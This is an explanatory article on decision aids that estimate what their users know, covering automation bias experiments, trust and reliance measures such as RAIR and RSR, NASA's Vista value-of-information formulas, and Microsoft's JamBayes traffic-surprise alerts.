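# AI decision aids that anticipate what their users believe, and misplaced trust in them

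## What a decision aid has to know about its user

A decision aid is a system that gives information or advice to a person who makes the final decision. Flight controllers, air-defence officers, refinery operators and doctors all use such aids, which range from alarm panels to systems built on large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Many aids show every user the same thing, but some estimate what the user already knows or believes and choose what to show on that basis. Engineers were building aids of this second kind for NASA's Mission Control in the 1990s. Research on them overlaps with an older literature on why people trust machines too much or too little, because an aid that selects what its user sees also limits what that user can check.

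On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The control room operators had more alarms than they could use, and their screens gave no overview of the process. The control system showed one control valve as open when it was shut. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, lists these failings alongside poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

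Suppose that control room had contained a better aid, with room for one more line of text, which could give the position of the valve. If the operators already know that the valve is shut, the line tells them nothing and keeps them from reading something else. If they think the valve is open because the panel indicates that it is, the line may be more useful than everything else on the screen. A designer who assumed that operators can see valve positions for themselves would have left the line out.

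The same difficulty lies behind a complaint about Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979. The President's Commission on the accident reported that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that the plant had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. But whether an alarm is important depends on what the person receiving it already knows. A supervisor who has just walked in can learn something from an alarm about a pump that the crew dealt with a minute ago, while the crew learns nothing new from it.

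Extra lines are not free, either. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, describe information overload as the point where the demands of processing information exceed a person's capacity to process it. Past some threshold, further information makes decisions less accurate. So repeating a known fact costs time and attention, while omitting a fact that the operator supposedly knows can cause the accident. For any single fact this looks like a good argument for showing it when in doubt. Apply the argument to several hundred facts and the result is the panel at Three Mile Island. (NASA's Vista project treated the choice as a calculation of what each displayed item was worth.)

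### What the operator has in mind

A decision aid's *user model* is its representation of what its user knows, believes or is likely to do. It can be an elaborate statistical model or a fixed, unwritten assumption, such as "operators can see valve positions for themselves".

A user model tries to capture, among other things, the user's *mental model*, meaning the person's own picture of how a system or situation works. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that experienced process operators remember the predictions and decisions they have worked out from the readings, which will be useful later, rather than the raw readings. Building up this knowledge takes time, so operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has just sat down can therefore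 need quite different information from the same screen than one who has been following the process. A log of displayed items would record what each had the chance to read but reveal little about what either had concluded.

A designer who builds a user model from interviews captures only the knowledge that users can state. Much of a skilled person's judgement rests on *tacit knowledge*, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but do not, or cannot readily, put into words. For example, an experienced operator may feel that a plant is running badly well before being able to name the reading responsible.

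Some of what experts state is also wrong. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly scenarios in which the cockpit automation failed in various ways, then asked them to describe how they had made their decisions. The pilots tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. An aid that accepted such a report would wrongly infer that the pilot had seen those cues.

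### Following the aid into error

Bainbridge's paper is best known for its account of what automation leaves people to do. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the remaining tasks, including monitoring the automation. But even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The operator also has to judge whether the computer is working properly, even though it was installed because it does the work better. When the computer fails, an operator whose skills have faded from disuse has to take over, just when the process most needs skill. Bainbridge saw a similar problem with advice. People who follow a computer's instructions react more slowly than people who work out the actions for themselves, and they get no practice in thinking.

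In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began to measure what they called *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated aid without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it.

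In *Automation*, the final report on a NASA-funded project, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students on a simplified flight task. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map for events that called for a button press. Half had an automated monitor that announced events and told them how to respond. These students knew the monitor could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

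Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the monitor also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six, even though evidence contradicting the instructions was on the same screen.

The students with the monitor did better overall than the unaided group, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events against 83.68. Compared with the unaided group, they gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events that the monitor handled properly and about six fewer on the other twelve. Their total was almost the same as the monitor's own score of 88, so they added almost nothing to it, even though they had perfectly accurate gauges in front of them.

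In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Adding a second crew member, ordering students to verify every instruction, and printing "Verify" beside each one made no difference. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under the ordinary training. It had no effect on omissions, perhaps because people can doubt a wrong instruction but not a missing one.

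*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of the subject, distinguishes a weak form, in which people follow the system without checking contrary evidence that is easily available, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. Displaying the evidence more prominently might cure the weak form, but it would do little for someone who has already seen the evidence and decided to trust the system over it. The button presses in Skitka's flight task don't show which form occurred, because a student who obeyed a wrong instruction may or may not have looked at the gauge first.

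### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that much later work builds on, Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. People often blur the two when they explain such results by saying that users trusted the machine too much. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does, which also depends on their intentions and circumstances. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or have little trust in it but use it because the workload is too heavy to manage without it.

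Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the aid is in the current situation. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the aid's capabilities, and distrust when it falls short of them. They also define *resolution* as how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who judges an aid's average reliability correctly can still have poor resolution if they give it the same moderate trust on cases it nearly always gets right and cases it usually gets wrong.

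The corresponding failures of behaviour are *overreliance*, following an aid when it is wrong, and *underreliance*, rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See give examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

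Researchers mostly measure trust by questionnaire, and reliance by recording whether people take the advice. The two measures can give conflicting results. Skitka's students guessed that the monitor announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. That estimate suggests they trusted the monitor too little, yet they repeatedly made errors by relying on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system did follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was a moderate 0.425, so self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

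A third measure, between attitude and behaviour, is how willing people say they would be to rely on an aid in future. Figliè and colleagues gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard or a chatbot for reading factory data, then asked how willing they would be to rely on it for later decisions. This measure suited the comparison because the dashboard made no recommendations that users could accept. However, it records only what people expect to do, not whether relying on the tool would have been wise.

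### A hundred cases

Counting how often people accept advice has the same weakness, as an invented example shows. A person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, each time giving an answer, seeing the aid's answer, and then giving a final one. Alone, the person would get 68 right and the aid would get 80. When the two agree, the person keeps that answer.

| First answers | Cases | What the person does | Right at the end |
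|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | Keeps the shared answer | 56 |
| Only the aid right | 24 | Switches in 18, refuses in 6 | 18 |
| Only the person right | 12 | Keeps own answer in 6, switches in 6 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 8 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 80 |

The aid raised the person's score from 68 to 80, which is what the aid scores alone. In 92 of the cases, at least one of the two had the right answer, so a person who always knew which to believe would have scored 92. Any score above 80 would count as *complementary performance*, in which a person and an aid together do better than either alone.

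Gaole He, Lucie Kuiper and Ujwal Gadiraju set out the usual measures in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). The *agreement fraction* is the share of final decisions that match the aid's. Here it is 88%, because the person agreed with the aid from the start in 64 cases and switched to its answer in another 24. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched, here 24 out of 36, or 67%.

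Two people can each switch 24 answers to match the aid's and end up with different scores, depending on which answers they switch. If one person switches the 24 where only the aid was right, the final score is 92. If the other's 24 include all 12 where only the person was right, the score is 68, the same as without the aid. Both people agree with the aid 88% of the time and switch in 67% of disagreements, so their acceptance rates don't show which of them the aid helped.

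Two other measures can. *Relative AI reliance*, or RAIR, looks only at the disagreements where the aid was right, and asks how often the person switched. *Relative self-reliance*, or RSR, looks only at those where the person was right, and asks how often the person stood firm:

RAIR = 18 / (18 + 6) = 75%

RSR = 6 / (6 + 6) = 50%

The final score is 56 + (24 × RAIR) + (12 × RSR). Somebody who always obeys the aid has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and also scores 80. The person in the example thought more but did no better, because the six correct recommendations they refused cancelled out the six correct answers of their own that they defended. With a RAIR of 75%, they would have had to defend more than half of their own correct answers to beat the aid.

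Even whether this person over-relies on the aid has no agreed answer. Figliè and colleagues list three tests that researchers use, and the results differ. Under the first, reliance is excessive if people accept advice more often than the aid is correct. This person does, accepting 88% of the advice from an aid that is correct 80% of the time. Under the second, reliance is excessive if people accept wrong advice more often than right advice. This person does not, and in the end agrees with 14 of the aid's 20 wrong answers (70%) and 74 of its 80 correct ones (93%). Under the third, reliance is excessive if the aid's advice leads people to abandon correct answers more often than wrong ones. This person does not do this either, at 50% for correct answers and 75% for wrong ones.

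Some of the disagreement comes from the eight cases where both the person and the aid were wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found the field split over how to count such cases. The older approach counts every wrong answer shared with the aid as overreliance. The approach behind RAIR and RSR leaves out cases where the person had already made the same mistake, because the aid did not lead them into it. That seems the better way to measure how the advice affected someone's judgement, but it misses one real harm, since agreement from the aid may stop a person from having second thoughts.

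Splitting the score matters because the overall figure can improve without people getting better at catching the aid's mistakes. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that listed the features behind the advice, meaning people took more of the good advice. They also lowered RSR compared with no explanation, meaning people gave up more of their own correct answers. The margins of error were wide. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was laid out. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a measurable change.

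A practical drawback of RAIR and RSR is that someone has to record the person's answer before the aid gives its own. Experimenters can arrange this, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so. But an officer whose screen already shows a recommendation never gives a first answer to compare. The review also found that 20 of the 22 studies relied on novices, who often had no experience of the task, so evidence from working professionals such as doctors is especially valuable.

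### Misjudging the user and misjudging the aid

These aids have long carried two risks. An aid can be wrong about what its user knows, and so leave out a fact the user doesn't know or give an expert so much familiar information that the one useful line is hard to find. Users can also misjudge the aid, following it on tasks it does badly or ignoring it on tasks it does well.

When an aid selects information according to its user's beliefs, a mistake about those beliefs can reinforce the user's own mistake about the plant. On an ordinary alarm panel, silence means that no sensor reading has crossed its limit. On a selective display, it means that nothing has happened that the operators don't already know about, which depends on what they know as well as on the state of the plant. Suppose the operators of a refinery believe that a closed valve is open. The aid has the valve's true position but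 wrongly assumes the operators know it, so it shows nothing. The operators have learned that the screen shows whatever they are missing, so they take the blank screen as confirmation that the valve is open. Better sensors would not help, because the aid's information about the valve was already correct.

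## How NASA's Vista chose what to show flight controllers

Vista was a series of programs that monitored live data from the Space Shuttle's engines and adjusted how much of it appeared on flight controllers' screens in Houston. Researchers at NASA and Rockwell, an aerospace company, began the project in 1991. It put a working aid into Mission Control and led two of its members, Horvitz and Barry, to develop a formula for the value of showing an operator one more piece of information. Their paper, *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (1995), based that value on what the operator would probably do with the information.

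The controllers monitored two large engines, called the orbital maneuvering system, and three banks of smaller thrusters. The large engines fired in "burns" that moved the Shuttle into orbit, between orbits and back towards Earth. If a reading looked wrong during a burn, the controllers had to decide quickly whether to continue, halt, or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing with a faulty engine could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle. Halting before the Shuttle reached its target velocity could force it to ditch in the ocean or miss its chance to re-enter.

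The main screen showed readings for all of these engines at once, in a fixed layout. Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues call it cluttered in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions* (1993). The screen also left out trends, so a controller who wanted to know how a tank had been emptying had to call up another screen with a large table of numbers. That was a lot to scan in a crisis, especially for newcomers to the team.

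### Diagnosing the engine

To choose what to show, Vista first estimated what was wrong. It used a *Bayesian network*, a map of causes and effects in which probabilities describe how strongly each cause influences its effects. In these engines, helium pushes fuel and oxidizer out of their tanks. The network linked the reading from each of two pressure sensors to the true helium pressure and to that sensor's condition. If one sensor reads low and the other reads normal, a failed sensor is a better explanation than a leak, which should have lowered both readings.

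Experienced controllers already reasoned this way. They suspected a sensor if its output rose and fell in a regular wave, or if it showed an increase in something that could only decrease. Barry, Horvitz and colleagues write in *Vista Goes Online* that these controllers could diagnose faults fairly easily while the instruments worked. Diagnosis became much harder once an earlier failure had knocked out many of the main sensors. The network could still estimate the probability of every fault from the remaining sensors and from how common each fault was.

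Vista-II, the version for live use, sorted the incoming readings into categories such as low, nominal and high, and recalculated the fault probabilities whenever a category changed. It then ranked four actions: continue the burn, stop it, or switch to one of two backup configurations. The ranking used a score for each action under each fault. These scores, like the starting probabilities, came from surveys of all the controllers who monitored such burns, and reflected what Barry and colleagues call the "gut feeling" of experienced staff. (Later research on chest X-rays estimates the value of information from recorded decisions instead.)

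When the probability of any fault passed a threshold, Vista replaced a short summary with a detailed list of faults. Panels about a troubled engine expanded and the others shrank, but each stayed in its usual position so that controllers could find it easily. Controllers could adjust the threshold and open any display themselves. A second threshold froze the diagnosis, because some faults look clear at first and then begin to resemble something else. The freeze would preserve an early diagnosis whether it was right or wrong.

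Vista-II entered service at Mission Control in 1993. It had an elaborate model of the engine, but its user model made only two fixed assumptions, that a controller needs more detail when a fault is likely and will choose the action with the highest expected score. It did not represent what a particular controller had noticed or believed.

### The value of revealing a reading

For the next version, Horvitz and Barry proposed the *expected value of revealed information*, or EVRI. It measures how much a decision improves when an ideal decision-maker, who reasons exactly as the expert network does, sees one more item.

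The calculation starts with a way to score an action. Given some evidence X, the expected score of action A is

score(A | X) = sum over all faults H of p(H | X) × u(A, H)

Here p(H | X) is the probability of fault H given evidence X, and u(A, H) is how well or badly action A turns out if H is the fault. "No fault" counts as one of the possible values of H.

The aid has access to all the evidence, while the screen shows only part of it. Using all the evidence, the aid finds the action with the highest score, which serves as its gold standard. Next it sets aside whatever is not on the screen and finds the best action again, with the same network but only the displayed evidence. Call that action A(shown). Repeating the step with an extra item e on the screen gives A(shown + e). The aid then scores both of these actions using all the evidence:

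EVRI(e) = score(A(shown + e) | all) − score(A(shown) | all)

The person picks an action based only on the evidence shown, but how good that action is still depends on all the evidence, because hiding a reading doesn't change the engine's condition.

An item therefore has an EVRI of zero if it leaves the best action unchanged. EVRI can also be negative. Suppose one reading suggests a leak, but other readings that aren't on the screen show that its sensor has failed. Displaying the first reading without the others could turn a correct decision into a wrong one. This is consistent with standard theory, in which free information cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker on average, because that average covers all the results a test might give, and Vista already had the result.

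EVRI does not account for the time it takes to read the display. *Net EVRI* does, by making the outcome depend on the delay t as well as the action A and the fault H, so that u(A, H) becomes u(A, H, t). The delay grows with the amount of information on the screen. An expert estimated how the chance of damaging or destroying an engine rose the longer a burn continued during a propellant failure. Showing information that would improve the decision can therefore have a negative net value if the engine is likely to explode while someone reads it.

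### Forecasting what the operator will do

Trainees do not reason like the expert network, and experts don't always do so either. The *expected value of displayed information*, or EVDI, therefore replaces the ideal decision-maker's single choice with a forecast of this operator's behaviour:

EVDI(e) = sum over actions A of P(A | shown + e) × score(A | all, t(shown + e))
− sum over actions A of P(A | shown) × score(A | all, t(shown))

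P(A | shown) is the probability that the operator takes action A after reading the current screen, and t(shown) is the time it takes to read that screen. The operator's beliefs affect the forecast of what they will do, but the aid's own diagnosis determines how good each action is.

Estimating the probability of every action a flight controller might take for every possible screen would have meant considering a very large number of situations, so Horvitz and Barry asked expert trainers to describe what trainees believed about the engines. The trainers found it easiest to start from the expert network, remove the distinctions and connections they thought trainees lacked, and revise the remaining probabilities. For example, if a trainer removed the link between a pressure reading and the condition of its sensor, the network would treat every low reading as a real drop in pressure. Given the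 contents of a screen, the revised network estimated how likely a trainee would think each fault was.

Predicting operators' actions from those beliefs required another assumption. One option was to assume that operators choose the action that scores best according to their own beliefs and preferences. The trainers described these preferences too, because novices and veterans weighed outcomes differently. A more cautious option was to assume only that operators are more likely to choose an action the better it looks to them. This allows for an operator who sees evidence of a leak, half believes it and carries on.

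In an invented example, the chance of a leak is 0.6 given all the evidence. Continuing the burn scores −100 if there is a leak and 0 if there is not, while halting scores −20 either way. Halting is the better choice for anyone who puts the chance of a leak above 0.2. The operator, who has seen only the core data, puts it at 0.1. The aid can add a graph of the pressure trend, but the time spent reading it would lower the score by 5 points.

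| On the screen | What the operator does | Expected score on all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Core data | Continues | 0.6 × (−100) = −60 |
| Core data and trend | Halts with probability 0.7, otherwise continues | 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × (−60) − 5 = −37 |

The EVDI of the graph is −37 − (−60) = 23, so the aid should show it. If the expert network would also put the chance of a leak at 0.1 on the core data alone, an ideal decision-maker would continue without the graph and certainly halt with it. The EVRI would then be 40, and the net EVRI 35. The net EVRI is 12 higher than the EVDI because there is a 0.3 chance that the real operator sees the graph and continues anyway, which loses 40 points.

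### When the aid is wrong about the operator

Now suppose the aid wrongly assumes the operator has already seen the trend on another screen. It forecasts that the operator will halt with probability 0.7 whether or not it shows the graph, for an expected score of −32. Showing the graph would only add a delay and lower that forecast score to −37, so the aid leaves it out. The operator, who has never seen the trend, continues the burn, and the true expected score is −60, which is 23 points lower than if the aid had shown the graph.

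Showing the graph to someone who already knows the trend is the opposite mistake, with a loss of 5. An aid that is unsure what the operator knows should compare the two losses. If q is the probability that the operator already knows the trend, the expected value of showing the graph is 23 × (1 − q) − 5 × q, which is positive when q is below about 82%. Horvitz and Barry noted that EVDI could account for uncertainty about what users had learned elsewhere.

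Choosing among many items at once is harder, because twenty optional items allow more than a million different screens, too many to evaluate one by one during an engine burn. Horvitz and Barry suggested adding items in ready-made groups, or judging each item separately against the rest of the display. Judging items separately can miss a pair of readings that reveal a leak only when seen together.

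These calculations also depend on the aid's diagnosis being right. If the operator's estimate of 0.1 was correct and the aid's 0.6 was wrong, continuing would score −10. Showing the graph would still persuade the operator to halt 70% of the time, for an expected score of −22 including the delay. The aid would calculate a gain of 23 points, but the actual result would be a loss of 12. Horvitz and Barry recognised this problem and hoped to give later systems ways to assess confidence in their own conclusions and detect when a person was likely to know better.

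One of their suggestions would have made such errors harder to catch. The aid could display only the smallest set of evidence that led to the gold-standard action, with an easy way to request more. This would save reading time, but the operator would see evidence that supported the aid's conclusion whether or not the hidden readings did, and would have no particular reason to request them.

### What NASA used and what anyone measured

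The user-modelling part of this theory barely reached live operations. Horvitz and Barry considered EVRI the better measure for Mission Control, because only experts made decisions during missions and the gold-standard assumption was more reasonable for them. EVDI required someone to model each kind of user's beliefs and actions, and they worried about the work this took. They saw EVDI as promising mainly for training. In 1995 a prototype of Vista-III used EVRI to highlight important readings in colour, a more conservative step than removing the others. Horvitz and Barry were still exploring the use of EVRI to add information or resize panels, and they expected NASA to certify Vista-III for flight within a year.

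There is little evidence that Vista helped anyone make better decisions. The propulsion team received the prototype "with enthusiasm", and experts and trainees later liked the evolving system. Before Vista-II was certified, Barry and colleagues reported that its probabilities and scores had worked extremely well in rigorous tests, but they gave no figures. A check also found that the trainers' models of trainees behaved like users at some level of training. None of these reports compares controllers' decisions with and without the aid, or records how often controllers followed a wrong recommendation. The reports do show that a probabilistic aid could run on live Shuttle data.

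### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

A trainer's model describes a typical trainee at some stage of training. It cannot reveal that this trainee has just noticed the pressure falling, or has forgotten it. Later researchers have tried to estimate such things from what people do. (A traffic service took up a narrower question, which was what would surprise a driver.)

Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Decision Supports based on Theory of Mind Modeling*, tested an aid of this kind in a bomb-disposal game. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for working out what others believe, want or intend. On each round, a player chose to defuse a bomb alone or call for help. Calling for help was worthwhile for harder bombs but used up time if teammates were far away. The aid used each player's choices to learn a small Bayesian network of the factors that seemed to influence that player.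 If the remaining time had no effect on someone's choices, they were probably overlooking it. The aid interrupted only when it could confidently predict the player's next choice and an expert program would have chosen differently.

The predictions were right 86.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the best of four standard methods. In a trial with 214 people, those who received targeted advice scored higher than those who got no advice, general tips, or the expert program's advice at random moments. People mostly followed the advice immediately, whether it was targeted (86.9%) or random (90.1%). But they later took account of the factor mentioned after 48.1% of targeted messages, compared with 22.7% of random ones.

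That result doesn't isolate the benefit of good timing, because the targeted messages also had different explanations, which pointed to a factor the player had overlooked. The researchers also used the aid's own model of the player to measure whether the player had changed. Since they did not set out to test wrong advice, the high rates of compliance don't show whether players would have rejected it.

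Advice also depends on why someone is about to make a mistake. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, modelled users who choose sensibly given what they remember, but whose memories decay. Their simulated user looks at an object in one room and then has to walk to the matching end of a T-shaped maze. A user who turns back to look again has probably forgotten the object. The assistant keeps many hypotheses about how forgetful the user is and what they remember, and gives more weight to those that best explain each step. The error in its estimate of forgetfulness fell by 90% within 45 steps.

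The assistant could then stay silent, remind the user of what they had seen, or, for a larger penalty, tell them where to go. It learned to leave users with good memories mostly alone, give more reminders to moderately forgetful users, and give direct instructions to those who would forget a reminder at once. All the users were simulated with the same kind of memory model that the assistant used to interpret their behavior. Real people also go back to a room for reasons other than forgetting.

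Socratic, a coaching program by Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), uses a related calculation. It infers where each member of a team intends to go, rather than what they believe, and interrupts when the expected gain from getting the team to agree on a plan exceeds, by a set margin, the penalty for interrupting. In a randomised trial with 30 people per group, each paired with a robot teammate, coached participants averaged 90.8 points in a box-moving task, against 78.6 for uncoached participants. In a flood rescue task, they saved an average of 6.1 victims out of seven, against 5.3. However, the coach could see the whole map while the players saw only part of it, so some of the gain may have come from the extra information rather than from inferring people's intentions.

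General-purpose AI models have done poorly at judging when to step in. In *MindHelper*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had them control a robot in simulated homes, where it was supposed to help only when a person's false belief or unstated goal was holding them up. For example, someone who is wrong about where the apple is needs no help until they go looking for it. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, stepped in on time in 10.59% of the cases that called for help. It stayed silent in 99.51% of the cases that did not, but a robot that never acted would score 100% on those. The researchers' own system, which kept one table of facts and another of what each person believed, stepped in on time in about 36% of the cases that called for help. It completed 14.36% of its tasks with the table of beliefs and none without it.

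In *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, Walsh (2023) inferred people's decision strategies from their behaviour and also studied what users know about the aid. Giving only the person or only the aid a model of the other had mixed effects, but giving each a model of the other improved the team's performance.

The closest recent test of Vista's idea is an experiment with 114 people in *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026). Participants watched 24 changing numbers from four drones and clicked on any that became critical. Before each 17-second scene, a briefing told them about most or few of the problems to come. A voice assistant then had too little time to announce everything. For half the participants, it described each problem in full, in order, until time ran out. For the rest, it planned its alerts around what the briefing had covered, saying only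 "battery low" to someone who already expected trouble with drone 3's battery.

People with the planned alerts caught 85.8% of problems, compared with 78.5% for people without them. Nearly all of the benefit came in scenes where the briefing had covered little, with 86.0% caught compared with 74.5%. The planner prioritized what people did not know, alerting them to 94.1% of the problems missing from their briefings, compared with 38.3% for the ordinary assistant. People eventually found the problem a shortened message referred to 95.3% of the time, compared with 97.9% for full messages. They did not rate the planner as reliably more competent or trustworthy, so the gain in performance did not depend on greater trust.

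The ordinary assistant worked through problems in order, so it never reached those that arose late in a scene. A better order alone might have narrowed the gap. Das and colleagues also point out that they varied the choice, timing and wording of alerts together, so the result cannot be credited to the shorter wording. Most importantly, the planner's information about its users was correct by design, because the briefings determined what users had been told. A deployed aid would have to infer this information and would sometimes be wrong. The experiment did not test what happens when an aid withholds something its user has missed.

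## A traffic service that alerts drivers to surprises

JamBayes was a traffic forecasting service for the Seattle area that could alert drivers to traffic they would not expect. Its designers had no record of what each user knew, as the briefings had provided in the drone experiment, so they used statistics on ordinary traffic to estimate what an experienced commuter would expect. A team at Microsoft Research started the project in 2002 out of frustration with Seattle's roads, according to *Machine Learning and Intelligence for Sensing, Inferring, and Forecasting Traffic Flows*. By 2005 more than 2,500 Microsoft employees relied on it every day, as Horvitz, Apacible and colleagues reported in *Prediction, Expectation, and Surprise*. Horvitz had earlier worked on Vista.

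### Two models of the same road

The service covered 22 bottlenecks on the highway system. Its main model, the forecaster, estimated how long each jammed bottleneck would stay jammed and how soon each clear one would jam. It was a single Bayesian network for all 22, so it could learn how trouble at one affected the others. It used data from road sensors, accident reports, weather, school terms, holidays and the schedules of big sporting events. On a phone, a small clock beside each bottleneck showed the forecast, with tick marks for the margin of error.

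Horvitz and colleagues trained the forecaster on three-quarters of 15 months of data and tested it on the rest, counting a forecast as right if it was within 15 minutes. Depending on the bottleneck, 65% to 87% of its forecasts of when a jam would clear were right, as were 84% to 98% of its forecasts of when one would form. Forecasting when a jam would form was easier partly because a forecast of "an hour or more" counted as right whenever the road stayed open for over an hour, and roads often stay open for many hours.

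An accurate forecast can be useless to someone who could have made it without help. A patent on the method, *Building and using predictive models of current and future surprises* (Horvitz, 2009), gives the example of telling a driver that a large city will be congested at rush hour.

JamBayes therefore had a second, much cruder model to represent the commuter. For each bottleneck, it recorded how often the road was jammed in each 15-minute slot of each day of the week, allowing for weather and holidays. It left out accidents, ball games and traffic elsewhere. If this model gave the road's state a probability of 0.10 or less, JamBayes marked the state as surprising and put an exclamation mark on the clock. Both a long jam on a Sunday afternoon and an open highway at rush hour could be marked as surprising.

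Horvitz and colleagues distinguish surprises from anomalies, which are unusual patterns in data. In an invented example, a stadium hosts a ball game on a Tuesday evening. The forecaster takes the game into account and puts the chance of a jam nearby at 95%, while the commuter model puts it at 8%. JamBayes would flag a jam because it would surprise a commuter who didn't know about the game, even though it wouldn't be unusual in the data. An anomaly detector built on the forecaster would instead flag a clear road, which had only a 5% chance but would look like an ordinary Tuesday to the commuter.

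The arithmetic is much the same in both cases. The commuter model is a user model because its designers limited its inputs to facts they thought commuters had.

The 0.10 rule misses some useful alerts. If a bottleneck jams on 30% of Friday afternoons, neither a jam nor a clear road is rare enough to flag, even though a commuter can't reliably predict which to expect and would benefit from knowing. The rule also ignores whether the driver can act on an alert, whereas Vista's formulas valued information by its effect on the decision. A surprising jam matters less to someone who can't take another route or leave later. JamBayes partly addressed this by letting users limit alerts to their own routes and commuting hours. Horvitz's patent goes further and describes estimating how relevant an alert would be to a particular person before sending it.

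### Forecasting a surprise

A driver may already be in a surprising jam by the time it has formed, so the team tried to predict surprises half an hour ahead. They stored each event that the commuter model had marked as surprising, with all the system's observations from at least 30 minutes before it. Then they trained another Bayesian network to predict such events from those observations.

In one example, after an accident on a southbound highway, the network predicted surprising traffic at the same spot half an hour later, as anyone who saw the crash might have. It also predicted surprises at several other bottlenecks. At certain times of day, it gave a 50% chance that traffic across Lake Washington would be surprisingly *light*, presumably because the crash was holding back cars that would otherwise have got there. Few commuters would work that out, even if they heard about the accident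 on the radio.

The commuter model supplied all the labels, and drivers never told the system what had surprised them. The network therefore learned to predict which events that model would rate as improbable. If the model's estimates of what commuters expect were wrong, the network learned the same errors.

To test the network, Horvitz and colleagues left out cases where a bottleneck was already in a surprising state. They compared the share of surprises missed with the *false positive rate*, the share of unsurprising moments that trigger an alert. They did not use overall accuracy because surprises are rare, so a program that never predicted one would score very well. When the system was allowed to miss about half of the surprises, the false positive rate fell to about 0.05 at many of the bottlenecks.

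A rate of 0.05 sounds low, but it applies to all the ordinary moments, and there are many of those. Take 1,000 moments at one bottleneck, and suppose that 5% of them, or 50, come half an hour before a surprise. The system catches 25. Of the other 950 moments, 5% also trigger an alert, which makes about 48 false ones. Only 34% of the alerts are true. This share is the *precision* of the alerts, and it depends heavily on how common surprises are:

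| Surprises per 1,000 moments | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| 50 | 25 | 48 | 34% |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 53% |

The last row is close to the best result possible in this setting. A state counts as surprising only if it occurs at most 10% of the time in the same conditions, so surprises can't occur in much more than 10% of moments. False alerts are more frequent on a route with several bottlenecks. If a commute crosses five bottlenecks and their false alerts are independent, the driver would still get at least one alert in about 23% of moments with no surprise anywhere on the route.

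Alerts with a precision of 34% can still be useful. On average, drivers benefit from acting on them if avoiding a real jam saves at least 1.9 times as much as a needless detour wastes. A higher threshold for sending alerts would reduce false ones but miss more surprises. Jones and Hansman, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describe a related trade-off in collision warnings, where alerting drivers earlier gives them more time to respond but makes more of the alerts unnecessary.

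### Putting a question mark on doubtful forecasts

JamBayes could also tell users when to doubt its forecasts. At one bottleneck, its forecasts of when a jam would clear were right 75% of the time, but a driver could not tell from that average which forecasts to doubt.

The team built a separate *reliability model* for each bottleneck. They ran the forecaster on test cases and labelled each forecast by whether it came within 15 minutes of the truth. Then they trained the reliability model to predict that label from everything the system could observe at the time. These models were usually simpler than the forecaster and depended on a few factors, such as how long nearby jams had lasted and how far they extended. For most bottlenecks, they predicted the forecaster's failures better than its average accuracy did. If a reliability model had proved accurate overall and rated the current forecast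 doubtful, JamBayes put a question mark on the clock.

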